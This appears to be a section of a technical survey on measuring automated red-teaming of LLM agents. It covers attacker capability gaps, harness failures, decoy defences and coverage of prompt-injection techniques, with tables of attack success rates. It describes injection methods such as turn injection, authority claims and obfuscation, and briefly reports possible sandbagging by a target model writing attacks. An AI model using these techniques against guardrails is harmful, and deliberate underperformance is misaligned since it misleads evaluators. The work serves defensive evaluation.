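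| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83 | 87 | 89 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21 | 18 | 30 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24 | 23 | 27 | 66 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Kimi K3 | 91 | 91 | 93 | 95 |

Against Gemini 4 Argon, the three weaker attackers made up to 45,000 queries between them without a success. If those had been independent tries with one fixed chance of success, a statistician could say with 95% confidence that the chance was below about 1 in 15,000. Yet Argon itself, as attacker, broke 13 scenarios with the same budget and 34 when the limit rose to 320 queries. Those 34 scenarios had weaknesses, and the weaker attackers found none of them within 150 queries. Their detection power for such weaknesses was therefore probably below 10%. (Another table in the same report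 gives Gemini 3.8 Flash a success rate of 0.9% against Argon instead of zero, which hardly changes the picture.)

The weaker attackers did nearly as well as Argon against Kimi K3, a capable Chinese model. A weaker attacker is good enough for testing a target that is easy to break. But its results are uninformative when the target is hard to break, which is when a developer would most like to report them.

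### The gap between attacker and target

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tried to predict an attacker's success from its capability relative to its target. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The attackers were 22 open models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the targets included commercial models such as OpenAI's o3.

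Safety-trained models usually refuse to write attacks, so the researchers first removed the attackers' safety training by fine-tuning each model on about 1,500 harmful examples, along with harmless ones to keep it useful. The fine-tuning changed no model's general test score by more than 4 points.

Each attacker then tried to make each target comply with the first 50 requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The researchers used four established attack methods:

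- PAIR revises the request after each failure.
- TAP also revises, but follows several branches and drops the weak ones.
- PAP rewrites the request using a list of persuasion techniques and never revises it.
- Crescendo works towards the request over several turns of conversation.

A request counted as broken if any of up to 25 attempts succeeded. For each pair, the researchers kept the result of the most successful method. To save money, they ran Crescendo and PAP on only some of the pairs, and on none of the commercial targets.

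They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from physics to law, and defined the capability gap as

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(x) = ln[x / (1 − x)]

The logit stretches the ends of the scale. Going from 0.90 to 0.95 counts for nearly four times as much as going from 0.50 to 0.55, which makes sense if the last few questions are the hardest. For each target the researchers fitted a straight line between the gap and the logit of the ASR. Their median line is

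logit(ASR) = 1.73 · gap − 0.79

An attacker that scores 0.60 and a target that scores 0.85 have logits of 0.41 and 1.73, so the gap is −1.33. For that gap, the line gives −3.09, which corresponds to an ASR of about 4%. For an attacker with the same score as the target, the gap is zero and the predicted ASR is about 31%. If this equal attacker can also break everything the weaker one breaks, the weaker one finds about 14% of what the equal one finds, and that share is its detection power measured against the equal attacker.

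The direction of this result is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. ASR rose with the attacker's score for every target, and the pattern held for PAIR on a second set of harmful requests, though success rates there were higher throughout. But the fits for individual targets differ widely from the median line. For a gap of −1.33, the median line predicts an ASR of 4%, while the separate fits for o3, o3-mini and o4-mini each predict about 35%, so a developer who used the median line to estimate detection power could be wrong by a factor of eight. The gap also explains less than half of the variation in ASR for these three OpenAI models. Of the 23 published fits that remain after excluding four unusual targets, 19 predict that an equally capable attacker succeeds on more than half of the requests.

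The four unusual targets are early Meta models, the three sizes of Llama 2 and the smaller Llama 3. An attacker scoring 0.60 should succeed on about 90% of requests to the smallest Llama 2, which scores 0.21, but the curve fitted to that model predicts about 11%. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 was trained to refuse so readily that it sometimes rejects ordinary users' harmless requests, and that Llama 3 8B was trained against attacks. Later Llama models lost this resistance. A low ASR can therefore reflect heavy safety training even when the attacker is far more capable than the target.

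The researchers also varied the judge inside the harness, which scores each attempt and gives the attacker feedback. They ran PAIR with two fixed attackers and a range of judges. When they counted a success on any of the 25 attempts, the choice of judge made almost no difference. When they counted only the attempt that the judge ranked highest, better judges gave higher success rates. A weak judge therefore had little effect on whether the attacker wrote successful attacks, but it was worse at identifying them. This finding depends on a separate classifier checking all 25 attempts afterwards. A harness that stops as soon as its own judge scores an attempt as a success lacks this check.

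Finally, Panfilov and colleagues used the median line to forecast how human red teamers will do. They assumed a human attacker would score 0.898 on MMLU-Pro. The line predicts that this attacker would have an ASR of 31% against a model with the same score, 11% against one that scores 0.95 and below 1% against one that scores 0.99. They conclude that people will become less effective as models improve. The forecast extends the line to attackers nobody tested. It assumes that exam skill indicates skill at deceiving a model, and that the four automated methods represent what people do. The researchers point out that people reuse tricks they discover in earlier cases, which these methods don't do. Near the top of the scale, the forecast also depends on a few exam questions, some of which may have wrong answer keys.

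### Whose capability counts when there is a guardrail

Panfilov and colleagues attacked chat models, where the same model has to recognize the attack and decline the request. The email agent divides this work between a guardrail and the agent's own model, so it isn't obvious which of the two to compare the attacker's score with.

AgentRedGuard, the small classifier for business agents, can't answer multiple-choice exam questions, so the gap between its score and the attacker's is undefined. The agent behind it may be among the strongest models available. The attacker has to get past both, which takes different skills. An injection gets past the classifier if it lacks the surface patterns the classifier has learned, but it also has to persuade an agent that may interpret the situation better than the attacker does.

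A weak guardrail is harder to detect with a weak attacker, because the agent ignores more of the injections that the guardrail lets through. Suppose 60% of a small model's injections pass the classifier, and the agent obeys one in a thousand of those. The combined ASR is 0.06%, and 1,000 attempts would produce no successes about 55% of the time. If a stronger attacker's injections pass the classifier at the same rate but the agent obeys one in ten of them, the ASR rises a hundredfold to 6%, even though the guardrail blocks the same share of injections.

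The comparison also depends on the type of guardrail. The attacker can't argue directly with Chrome's critic and has to persuade the agent first. Persuasion doesn't work against a rule that forbids sending attachments to new addresses, so a more capable attacker helps there only if the rule has a gap that takes some ingenuity to find.

There is little evidence that general capability protects a guardrail. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* reports that, on classification tasks, larger models are not consistently more robust without explicit safety training. Results for agents are mixed. In the public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, the correlation between a model's score on hard science questions and its ASR was −0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance. Capability may matter more within a model family. Attacks succeeded 0.5%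 of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against the smaller Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against the smallest, Haiku 4.5. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) reports the same tendency among OpenAI's models. Models in a family tend to share training methods, which would explain why capability predicts resistance better within families than across them. Kimi K3's poor resistance fits this explanation.

It is therefore better for the developer to measure each component separately. To test the classifier, they can put an agent behind it that readily follows injected instructions, collect injections that work with the classifier off, and count how many still work with it on. They need to start with working injections because plenty of text gets past a classifier simply by being harmless. To test the strong agent, they need a strong attacker.

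### General ability and skill at attacking

The capability gap is also informative only if exam scores track attack skill. They roughly do across models not trained to attack, but such training can greatly change a model's attack skill.

In *SIRAJ*, Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to attack agents, using the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 as its teacher. They had R1 attack simulated agents and reason under four headings: what the test case requires, why earlier attempts failed, which strategy to try, and how to carry it out. They trained the small model on about 1,950 of R1's successes, then trained it further against an agent built on GPT-5-mini, rewarding attacks that worked.

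The test used 384 cases, some with a malicious user and some with planted content. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of initially refused cases in which the attacker succeeded within three attempts.

| Attacker | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini, safety prompt | o4-mini, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 25.9% | 25.5% | 36.8% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
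| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.6% | 52.2% | 55.8% | 30.6% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, four headings | 50.3% | 54.3% | 64.3% | 36.5% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 49.7% | 54.3% | 64.3% | 37.2% | 50.5% |

Training doubled the small model's average success rate, putting it 6 points above R1's. When R1 also uses the four headings, that lead shrinks to half a point, which is practically a tie. R1 also stayed ahead on agents whose tools were not in the small model's training data. Still, the small model matched R1, its teacher, on most of the test at about one eightieth the size. A developer who judged this attacker by Qwen3-8B's exam score would badly underestimate it.

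The same thing happens with large models. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5.5 against a range of defending models that were learning to resist it. The resulting model, GPT-Red, beat human red teamers on one set of scenarios. On ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, GPT-Red and ordinary GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. Their general ability is presumably close, since GPT-Red was trained from GPT-5.5. A test with only easy tasks would not have shown the difference between them.

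Kurakin and colleagues considered ExploitBench, which measures how well models exploit software flaws, as a better predictor of attack success. Argon had by far the highest score, 87%, and was also by far the best attacker. But GLM-5.3 scored 54% and Kimi K3 only 32%, yet each broke about 3% of scenarios when Argon was the target. The comparison included only five attackers, so ExploitBench looks promising but unproven.

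Attack skill also has separable parts. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes criticising a failed attack from proposing the next one. In each comparison, the target, critic and proposer used the same underlying model, so differences in capability can't explain the results. The comparisons varied whether the criticism or the proposal came from the target's own session, which still held the record of the failed attempt, or from a fresh session. The judge checked whether the simulated environment had actually changed as the attacker wanted.

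| Who criticises | Who proposes | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Fresh session | 57.3% |
| Target's session | Fresh session | 63.2% |
| Target's session | Target's session | 46.2% |

The target's session is a good critic because it knows what happened. When the researchers removed its reasoning from the record, ASR fell by 6 to 17 points. It is a poor proposer partly because it refuses. Refusals rose from 14% of tasks to 48% when the target had to write the attack itself. Yet in one setup, GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's own agent framework, it refused only 3.6% of the time and ASR still dropped by more than 20 points. The proposals were simply worse. Kang and colleagues call this consistent with sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, but do not claim to know the cause. (The paper prints the same figures for direct attacks in two different domains, which looks like a copying error, so the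 overall averages are safer to use than the breakdowns.)

The three arrangements differ by 17 points, even though all have a gap of exactly zero under the capability-gap formula and so should do equally well. Attack skill depends on the harness as well as the model, so a developer who reports only the attacker model's name leaves out much of what determines detection power.

### Failures that come from the harness

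Refusal by the attacker is the easiest of these failures to overlook. *ATTCK-R* (2026) reports that most safety-trained models won't write attacks even when told the purpose is red teaming, and that those that do comply tend to write weak ones. *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment* (Nathanson, Williams and Matuszek, 2025) studied more than 6,000 exchanges between pairs of models and found a correlation of −0.93 between how often the attacker refused and how much harm resulted, but only 0.51 between harm and the attacker's size relative to its target. A large attacker that often refuses can therefore make almost any target look safe. The developer should report the share of attempts in which the attacker actually wrote an attack, and exclude the rest from the ASR.

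An attacker can also write something useless without refusing. Panfilov and colleagues found that some models couldn't keep to the required format and submitted nothing, which they counted as failures. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025), Qwen3 235B generally failed because it told the target what it was planning to ask. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes thanked the target after a partial success and asked nothing further. Both models are large and capable, and both failures are easy to spot by reading a few transcripts.

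Some attackers are used to test models unlike those they were trained against. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results from Shade, an attacker that the security company Gray Swan trained against Claude models, and warns that this training makes comparisons with other models unreliable. Another company's model might resist Shade's attacks only because Shade was never trained against anything like it. Wallace and colleagues found the same specialisation in an early version of GPT-Red, whose attacks on one model often failed on others.

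The attacker may also learn too little from each attempt. When Kurakin and colleagues let Gemini 3.8 Flash read Argon's private reasoning, it broke 8 of the 100 scenarios instead of none. A real attacker would rarely see that reasoning, but a developer can give the harness every advantage available because the aim is to find weaknesses rather than imitate a particular attacker.

Misleading feedback is worse than no feedback. *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (Soosahabi and Namsani, 2026) tested a guardrail that answers detected attacks with a decoy, a reply that sounds cooperative but contains nothing harmful. It compared this guardrail with an ordinary one that refuses. Both used the classifier Llama Guard 3 to detect attacks on the chat model Vicuna-13B. Each attack program pursued 50 harmful goals and stopped working on a goal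 once its own judge classified an attempt as successful.

| Attack program | Guardrail's reply | Successes announced (of 50) | Real successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFUZZER | Refusal | 23 | 10 |
| GPTFUZZER | Decoy | 48 | 0 |
| PAIR | Refusal | 8 | 5 |
| PAIR | Decoy | 43 | 0 |

With decoys, GPTFUZZER stopped after about six or seven attempts per goal on average, compared with more than 30 without them. The decoys ended the search before the program reached the classifier's blind spots, which were the same in both conditions. A developer who trusted the program's judge would wrongly conclude that the guardrail was hopeless, while one who checked the results by hand would find no real success and might wrongly conclude that it was excellent.

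Decoys may be a worthwhile defence against automated attackers. But Soosahabi and Namsani note that they don't work on an attacker who can check the outcome directly and easily, and an attacker who asked for an attachment knows whether it has arrived. The developer should switch decoys off while testing, or have the harness check the mock mailbox and continue until the budget runs out.

A developer can find many of these faults by first running the harness on a target known to be weak, such as an older model with no guardrail. If the attacks fail there too, the fault is probably in the harness. A harness needs to pass this check, but passing doesn't show that it can detect weaknesses in a strong target. Using the same harness, Gemini 3.8 Flash broke 89 of 100 scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash but had no success against Argon.

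## Which kinds of attack the search has covered

An attacker model can be strong enough to break a target and still generate only one kind of attack. Suppose the email agent's developer reads the 40 successful injections and finds that every one pretends to come from the user's IT department. The attack success rate (ASR) is still 4% of attempts, and the developer can't tell from it whether injections in other languages, for example, failed or were never tried.

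Fuzzing has the same problem, since a hundred crashes may all come from one small part of a program. Fuzzers deal with it by measuring code coverage.

### Code coverage and what it predicts

Code coverage is the share of a program that the tests have run. Line coverage counts lines, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision. For example, a mail filter might mark a message as allowed, change the mark to blocked if the recipient is unknown, and then return the mark. One test with an unknown recipient runs every line but never follows the branch for a known recipient, so branch coverage is 50%. Edge coverage, which the fuzzer AFL records, counts jumps between blocks of code.

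Testers care about coverage because tests can't reveal a bug in code they never run. If 30% of a program has not run, the tester knows to look there next. But code that has run can still contain bugs. A line that divides one number by another can run a million times without trouble and crash only when the second number is zero.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tested how well code coverage predicts a test suite's ability to find bugs. They built 31,000 suites for five Java programs, the largest of which had 724,000 lines, by drawing at random from the developers' own tests. They then planted small faults in copies of each program and counted how many each suite caught. Larger suites covered more code and caught more faults, but among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and faults caught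 was only low to moderate. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted no better than line coverage. They concluded that coverage is useful for finding undertested parts of a program but is a poor target.

Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) asked a related question about fuzzers in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*. They ran ten fuzzers for 23 hours on 24 programs. Coverage correlated very strongly with the number of bugs found, but ranking the fuzzers by coverage did not agree strongly with ranking them by bugs. This can happen because a correlation can come mostly from large differences between good and poor runs, whereas a ranking often depends on small differences between fuzzers that all work fairly well.

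Even in ordinary software, where everyone agrees on what to count, high coverage does little to show that the tests would have found the bugs, though low coverage is strong evidence that they would have missed some.

### Why a classifier has no equivalent

A rule-based permission system is ordinary code, so its developer can measure branch coverage. That measure isn't useful for a classifier, which carries out the same multiplications on every text it reads, so one harmless email runs all of its code.

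*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), a system for testing neural networks, proposed replacing line coverage with neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above a set threshold. This seemed a natural counterpart to line coverage, and other researchers built testing tools around it. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reported that increasing neuron coverage on image networks produced test sets that found fewer defects, with inputs that looked less natural and predictions that were more lopsided. A neuron may not have a specific job, as a line of code usually does, so activating it may not test anything in particular.

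Red teamers have therefore turned to dividing up the attacks instead of the target. Code coverage is measured against a list of the program's parts, which is complete because it is derived from the program itself. Attack types are chosen by whoever writes the list, so they may not match the places where a guardrail is weak.

### What an untested class can hide

There is still a good reason to divide up the attacks, and Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, set it out as an inequality. Let C be a set of classes of attack. For each class c, let R(c) be the target's survival rate, the share of scenarios in which it withstands the best attacker who uses only that class. An evaluation that tests a smaller set of classes, S, can find the lowest survival rate within S. Since every class in S is also in C,

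min R(c) over S ≥ min R(c) over C

Suppose the email agent survives three tested classes of attack in 96%, 92% and 90% of scenarios. Its worst tested result is 90%. If its survival rate against a fourth, untested class were 95%, including that class would leave the worst result at 90%, but if the rate were 40%, the worst result would drop to 40%. Leaving out a class can therefore only raise the worst reported result or leave it unchanged.

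An attacker who can switch between classes can break more scenarios than one limited to a single class. If two classes each break 20 of the 50 scenarios, with no overlap, the survival rate is 60% against each class alone but 20% against an attacker who uses both. The lowest survival rate for any single class is therefore an upper limit on survival, and the true rate can be well below it.

Damianakis and Psounis illustrate the gap with figures from Google's 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*. The figures are for Gemini 3.8 Flash, an older and smaller model. Given 150 attempts per scenario and a free choice of method, an adaptive attacker failed to break the model in 60% of tool-use scenarios. When the attacker had to use turn injection, in which planted text imitates the structure of a conversation, it failed in only 36% of the same scenarios.

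The unrestricted attacker did worse even though it could have used turn injection too, so it must have spent its attempts on other techniques or used this one badly. Turn injection alone showed that at least 64% of the scenarios had a weakness, and the unrestricted attacker broke 40%, so its detection power on these scenarios was at most 40/64, or about 63%. The example therefore illustrates weak searching within a class as much as the effect of leaving a class out.

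The inequality also assumes the best possible attacker in each class. If a harness writes one clumsy injection in French and the injection fails, the harness has tried attacks in other languages but has not measured R for them.

The form of an attack can greatly affect whether it succeeds. In *The Framing Gap* (2026), which Damianakis and Psounis also cite, Rahman and Kim presented one data leak to GPT-4o in different ways, and its success rate went from 0% to as much as 100%.

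### Ways of dividing up the attacks

The simplest way to classify attacks is by the harm they cause. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses six risk categories, including data theft and improper tool use, and counts a category as covered once at least one attack in it scores above a threshold. The paper's harness covered all six on the open model GPT-OSS-20B and found 47 validated vulnerabilities, while experts testing manually found 12.

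Full coverage of this kind takes only six successful attacks, and all six could use the same trick, because the categories describe the harm and not how the attacker caused it. For example, an injection that poses as the IT department can ask the email agent to forward an attachment, delete a folder or reveal a password. These are three different harms, but they may all exploit the same weakness in the guardrail's classifier. To prevent this, Wei and colleagues also require the attacks to differ from one another, but then the difficulty is how to measure that difference.

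*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) searches for attacks across a grid of 100 cells, made by crossing ten risk categories with ten attack styles, such as role play and misspelling. The harness takes an attack from the grid, picks a cell, and has the attacker model rewrite the attack to suit that cell's risk and style. It runs the new attack on the target, and a judge compares the target's answer with the one that the cell's current attack produced. The attack that produced the more harmful answer stays in the cell. Each attack can hold only its own cell, so the search can't fill the grid with copies of one very effective attack. The method reached an ASR above 90% on every chat model tested.

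The main weakness of a grid is its labels. If the harness asks the attacker model for role play and labels whatever it returns as role play, a full grid may show only that the model received 100 different instructions. A developer could also add 20 cells by splitting one style into three. Even a full grid leaves out any row its designers didn't think of.

Embedding distance measures the variety of attacks without hand-made categories. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The tester averages the distance between all pairs of successful attacks. A high average indicates varied text, but not necessarily varied technique, because two copies of one attack with different harmful goals lie far apart. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* that attackers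 rewarded for diversity raised this kind of score by changing capitalisation and adding irrelevant opening words.

Some testers instead measure how evenly the successes fall across categories. He, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, use normalised entropy,

H = −Σ p ln p / ln K

where K is the number of categories and p is the share of findings in each. It is 1 when the findings spread evenly over every category and 0 when they all fall in one. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as attacker model, H for the type of harm was 0.90. With the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite it was 0.59, although the smaller model had the higher ASR on one of the two benchmarks, 42.3% against 37.8%. Evenness is a risky thing to aim for, though. Ten findings split 8, 1 and 1 over three categories give H = 0.58. Throwing away seven of the eight gives H = 1, so the search that found less gets the better score.

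The last option is a published taxonomy of techniques, which lists ways of constructing an attack regardless of its goal. Technique coverage is the share of listed techniques for which at least one attack succeeded. Changing an attack's capitalization doesn't increase coverage, since the technique stays the same, and different harnesses can use the same list. This measure can be gamed too. A taxonomy's author can inflate coverage by splitting the techniques their own attacker is good at into many narrow entries. An attacker can also combine five techniques in one injection and get credit for all five when it succeeds, even if only one contributed to the success.

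### High success from a narrow search

Coverage is worth reporting only if it sometimes leads to a different conclusion than ASR. He and colleagues provide a clear example. Their harness, ASPIRE, starts from a description of the agent's tools and maps the routes by which outside text could lead to a harmful action, for instance from a calendar entry through the agent's planning to an outgoing email. One component then explores by proposing tests for harms and routes that have few or none, and another exploits earlier results by repairing tests that nearly worked and extending those that did. Each distinct combination of harm, injection method and place of injection with at least one success counts as a vulnerability.

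| Components running | ASR (share of tests) | Distinct vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

A developer who chose between the first two by ASR would pick the one that found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities. He and colleagues confined the exploit-only version to candidates from the first look at the agent's tools, so it was bound to be narrow. The comparison therefore shows that ASR doesn't reveal when a search is narrow, but it doesn't show that searching for successful attacks makes a search narrow. The count of 96 also depends on how vulnerabilities are divided. If the agent trusts anything that resembles a routine business notice, that one fault can appear as many combinations across mail, calendar and files.

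The same disagreement appears when comparing defences. He et al. ran ASPIRE against agents with three defences: Spotlighting, which marks outside text as untrusted; MELON, which reruns the agent with the user's task hidden to see which actions don't depend on it; and PI-Guard, an input classifier. The ASRs below are for AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, bank and travel agents. Damianakis and Psounis report the vulnerability counts from the same work.

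| Defence | ASR (52.4% with none) | Distinct vulnerabilities removed |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | 45.9% | 7.3% |
| MELON | 51.0% | 18.8% |
| PI-Guard | 42.0% | 12.5% |

MELON barely lowered ASR, but it removed the most vulnerabilities of the three defenses. This can happen because a harness that shifts its tests toward attacks that still work can keep ASR high even as fewer attacks work. None of the three defenses reduced the number of injection methods that worked in at least one case. The differences between the defenses are small enough that a repeat run could change their ranking, and on the second benchmark MELON lowered ASR nearly as much as PI-Guard did.

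ASPIRE chose which harm to pursue and wrote the user's request itself. The older harnesses in the same paper, whose success rates stayed below 1%, were given both the harm and the request. Because the threat models differ, ASPIRE's success rates do not show that it is a better attacker than the older harnesses.

### A sweep through 132 sub-techniques

AutoPI, the harness that Damianakis and Psounis built, searches with the aim of covering the kinds of attack in PIAtlas, a taxonomy they published earlier in 2026. PIAtlas groups injections into six classes by the feature of the text that the attack relies on. These features are how the text is presented as an instruction, where it appears to come from (structural spoofing), whether a defence can read it (obfuscation), the reasons it gives (social engineering), the situation it describes (scenario framing) and the form of reply it demands (output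 coercion). The version used in AutoPI divides the classes into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques.

For each scenario, AutoPI can first try a fixed seed that comes with the benchmark. It then prompts the attacker model to write one short injection for each sub-technique, given the sub-technique's definition, the user's task and the harmful goal. Finally, it rewrites each failed injection three times, keeping the sub-technique and using a judge's diagnosis of the failure. That allows 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts per scenario, and the search stops at the first success. A shorter version leaves out the rewriting. A third version skips the sweep through sub-techniques and only rewrites the seed, up to 600 times.

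The main test used 949 AgentDojo scenarios, with the benchmark's own program deciding whether each harmful goal was met. The open model Qwen3.6-35B served as attacker model, judge and target, with no guardrail around it. The three rival attackers were:

- Climbing the Hill, a small model trained by reinforcement learning against targets of increasing strength
- PIMiner, the harness from *Agent Against Agent*, which builds a library of strategies beforehand
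- AutoDojo, which has a language model optimise injections and needs no training

One attempt by PIMiner takes about 24 times as much computing as one by AutoPI, because PIMiner's attacker writes about ten thousand tokens (word fragments) each time. Damianakis and Psounis therefore limited every attacker to the computing that AutoPI's full run had used, about 51 GPU-hours, and counted training towards that limit. The ASR in the table is the share of scenarios each attacker broke within the limit. The coverage figures come from longer runs, in which AutoPI's rivals had more computing than the limit allowed.

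| Attacker | Attempts per scenario | ASR at equal cost | Techniques (of 34) | Sub-techniques (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 41 | 84.1% | 21 | 38 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the seed | 601 | 68.2% | 20 | 35 |
| PIMiner | 32 | 57.3% | 22 | 48 |
| AutoPI, sweep and rewriting | 529 | 42.9% | 31 | 78 |
| AutoPI, sweep alone | 133 | 24.4% | 26 | 54 |
| The seed, unchanged | 1 | 10.4% | 5 | 5 |

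AutoDojo doesn't run on the hardest group of scenarios, so it has no comparable ASR. It covered 21 techniques and 38 sub-techniques.

The attacker with the highest ASR broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's sweep while using ten fewer techniques. More than 99% of its successes included a claim of authority, and 95% included an argument that the agent had some obligation to comply. PIMiner's three most-used techniques appeared in 93%, 74% and 72% of its successes. ASPIRE's comparison lacked this evidence. These attackers were built to succeed, with no instruction to limit their techniques, and they kept returning to the same few methods because those worked. This narrow range also matters when a developer uses the successful attacks to train a guardrail.

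AutoPI's sweep succeeded with six techniques that no rival made work, including encoding, switching language and fictional framing. It never succeeded with fragmented text, rewording or emotional appeals, all three of which worked for rivals. A developer with only AutoPI's results might have wrongly concluded that the target resists emotional appeals.

The equal-cost rule suits a developer, who pays for computing. A real attacker risks getting caught with each failed email, and the ranking changes when methods are compared by failed attempts. On the first attempt, Climbing the Hill broke 42.6% of scenarios and PIMiner broke 31.9%. AutoPI's first attempt was the unchanged seed, which broke 10.4%.

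The attacks succeeded in far fewer scenarios against a robust target. With Claude Haiku 5.5 as the target, AutoPI's full sweep broke six of 97 scenarios, PIMiner and Climbing the Hill each broke five, and the unchanged seed broke four. Damianakis and Psounis correctly describe AutoPI's ASR as 20% to 50% higher than its rivals', but the difference is one or two scenarios. The sweep's six successes covered nine techniques, compared with seven for Climbing the Hill.

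### A strong seed and a weak one

The two versions of AutoPI use the same attacker model, judge and target, so their results differ because of where the search starts. In 529 attempts each on AgentDojo, rewriting the seed broke 67.0% of scenarios with 20 techniques, while the sweep broke 42.9% with 31. About 99% of the successful rewrites kept at least one of the seed's techniques. Rewriting had produced all 20 of its techniques by the hundredth attempt, while the sweep had found 24 by then and seven more by the end.

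To explain this, Damianakis and Psounis conjecture that successful injections lie in separate regions, one for each technique, with gaps that small edits seldom cross. Rewriting a good seed explores the region next to it thoroughly. The results are consistent with the conjecture but don't prove it.

AgentDojo's seed is strong because someone wrote it for AgentDojo. The researchers reused it unchanged on IPI Arena, a set of 41 scenarios covering tool use, coding and computer use, and it broke none of them. With 529 attempts per scenario, rewriting the seed broke 12 scenarios across three classes, and the sweep broke 14 across four. The seed no longer had an advantage in ASR, but a difference of two scenarios out of 41 is too small to show that the sweep is better. The sweep was also at a disadvantage because the attacker model declined some of the goals. As a result, 24% of the sweep's attempts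 produced no usable injection, and an unbroken scenario received an average of 378 real attempts instead of 529.

Running both versions on AgentDojo broke 670 scenarios (70.6%), only about two points more than rewriting the seed alone. The sweep therefore mostly added different ways to break scenarios that rewriting the seed also broke. Whether that variety is worth a second run depends on what the developer wants. If a new classifier is about to block the seed's techniques, for example, the other techniques will be the ones that matter.

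### How much of the lead is circular

AutoPI writes its injections from PIAtlas, and the coverage score counts entries in PIAtlas, so AutoPI ought to score well. Damianakis and Psounis ran several checks on this advantage.

Three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each successful text without knowing which attacker wrote it, and a label counted if two of the three agreed. Of 132 successes from the sweep, 73% contained the sub-technique that AutoPI had asked for and 78% contained the requested technique, so labelling each text by what AutoPI had requested would have been wrong about a quarter of the time.

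The labels also contain errors. When checked against a reference set, 89% of the sub-techniques that a single call named were correct, and the call found 87% of those present. Coverage counts a technique after one success, so one false label is enough to add a technique, just as one false alarm is enough to add a broken scenario to ASR@k. Each success is another chance for a false label, so these errors probably raised coverage more for Climbing the Hill, which had nearly twice as many successes as the sweep. However, the labelling model's safety filter blocked some texts, which excluded 62 of PIMiner's broken scenarios, about 10% of its total.

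They also compared attackers at the same number of successes, for the same reason that Inozemtseva and Holmes compared test suites of the same size. With 98 successes each, the sweep covered 22.9 techniques on average, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. This reduces the sweep's lead over PIMiner from nine techniques to two or three. Much of the nine-technique lead consists of techniques that worked only occasionally.

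For the last check, which used no taxonomy, the researchers replaced the goals with placeholders and measured embedding distances and the Vendi score, which estimates how many different texts a collection contains. For a hundred texts, the score ranges from 1 if they are all copies of one text to 100 if they are completely unrelated. The score was 9.7 for 98 successes from the sweep, 9.7 for PIMiner, 5.9 for Climbing the Hill and 3.4 for AutoDojo. With a second embedding model, PIMiner was clearly ahead of the sweep. When the researchers left out the scenarios that the seed breaks on its own, the sweep led with both models.

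Together, these checks support the claim that the sweep's attacks are more varied than those of Climbing the Hill and AutoDojo. The evidence that they are more varied than PIMiner's is weaker. On IPI Arena, each PIMiner injection combines about five techniques, while each of the sweep's combines fewer than two. With eight successes each, PIMiner covered 16.9 techniques there and the sweep covered 8.8. Damianakis and Psounis also found PIMiner ahead of the sweep on AgentDojo when they cut every attacker to eight successes, but the sweep led from about 60 successes. Because the ranking depends on the number of successes, the score should be reported with its sample size.

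All of Damianakis and Psounis's figures come from one attacker model and one taxonomy. AutoPI varies only the wording of an injection, not where the text goes or what harm it is meant to cause, and it leaves out the meaningless-looking strings that optimisation programs produce. The search stops at the first success, so the order in which it tries techniques affects which ones get credit. Obfuscation came near the end, so its count is probably too low.

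### Coverage for a guardrail

The main runs had no guardrail, but Damianakis and Psounis also replayed successful injections against three defences that control what an agent may do. On 351 scenarios, 7.7% of the injections worked again against Progent, 8.3% against ROPE and 2.6% against DRIFT. AutoPI had written the injections with no defence in place and did not adapt them, so an attacker who did adapt them would do at least as well. The defences also lowered the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points.

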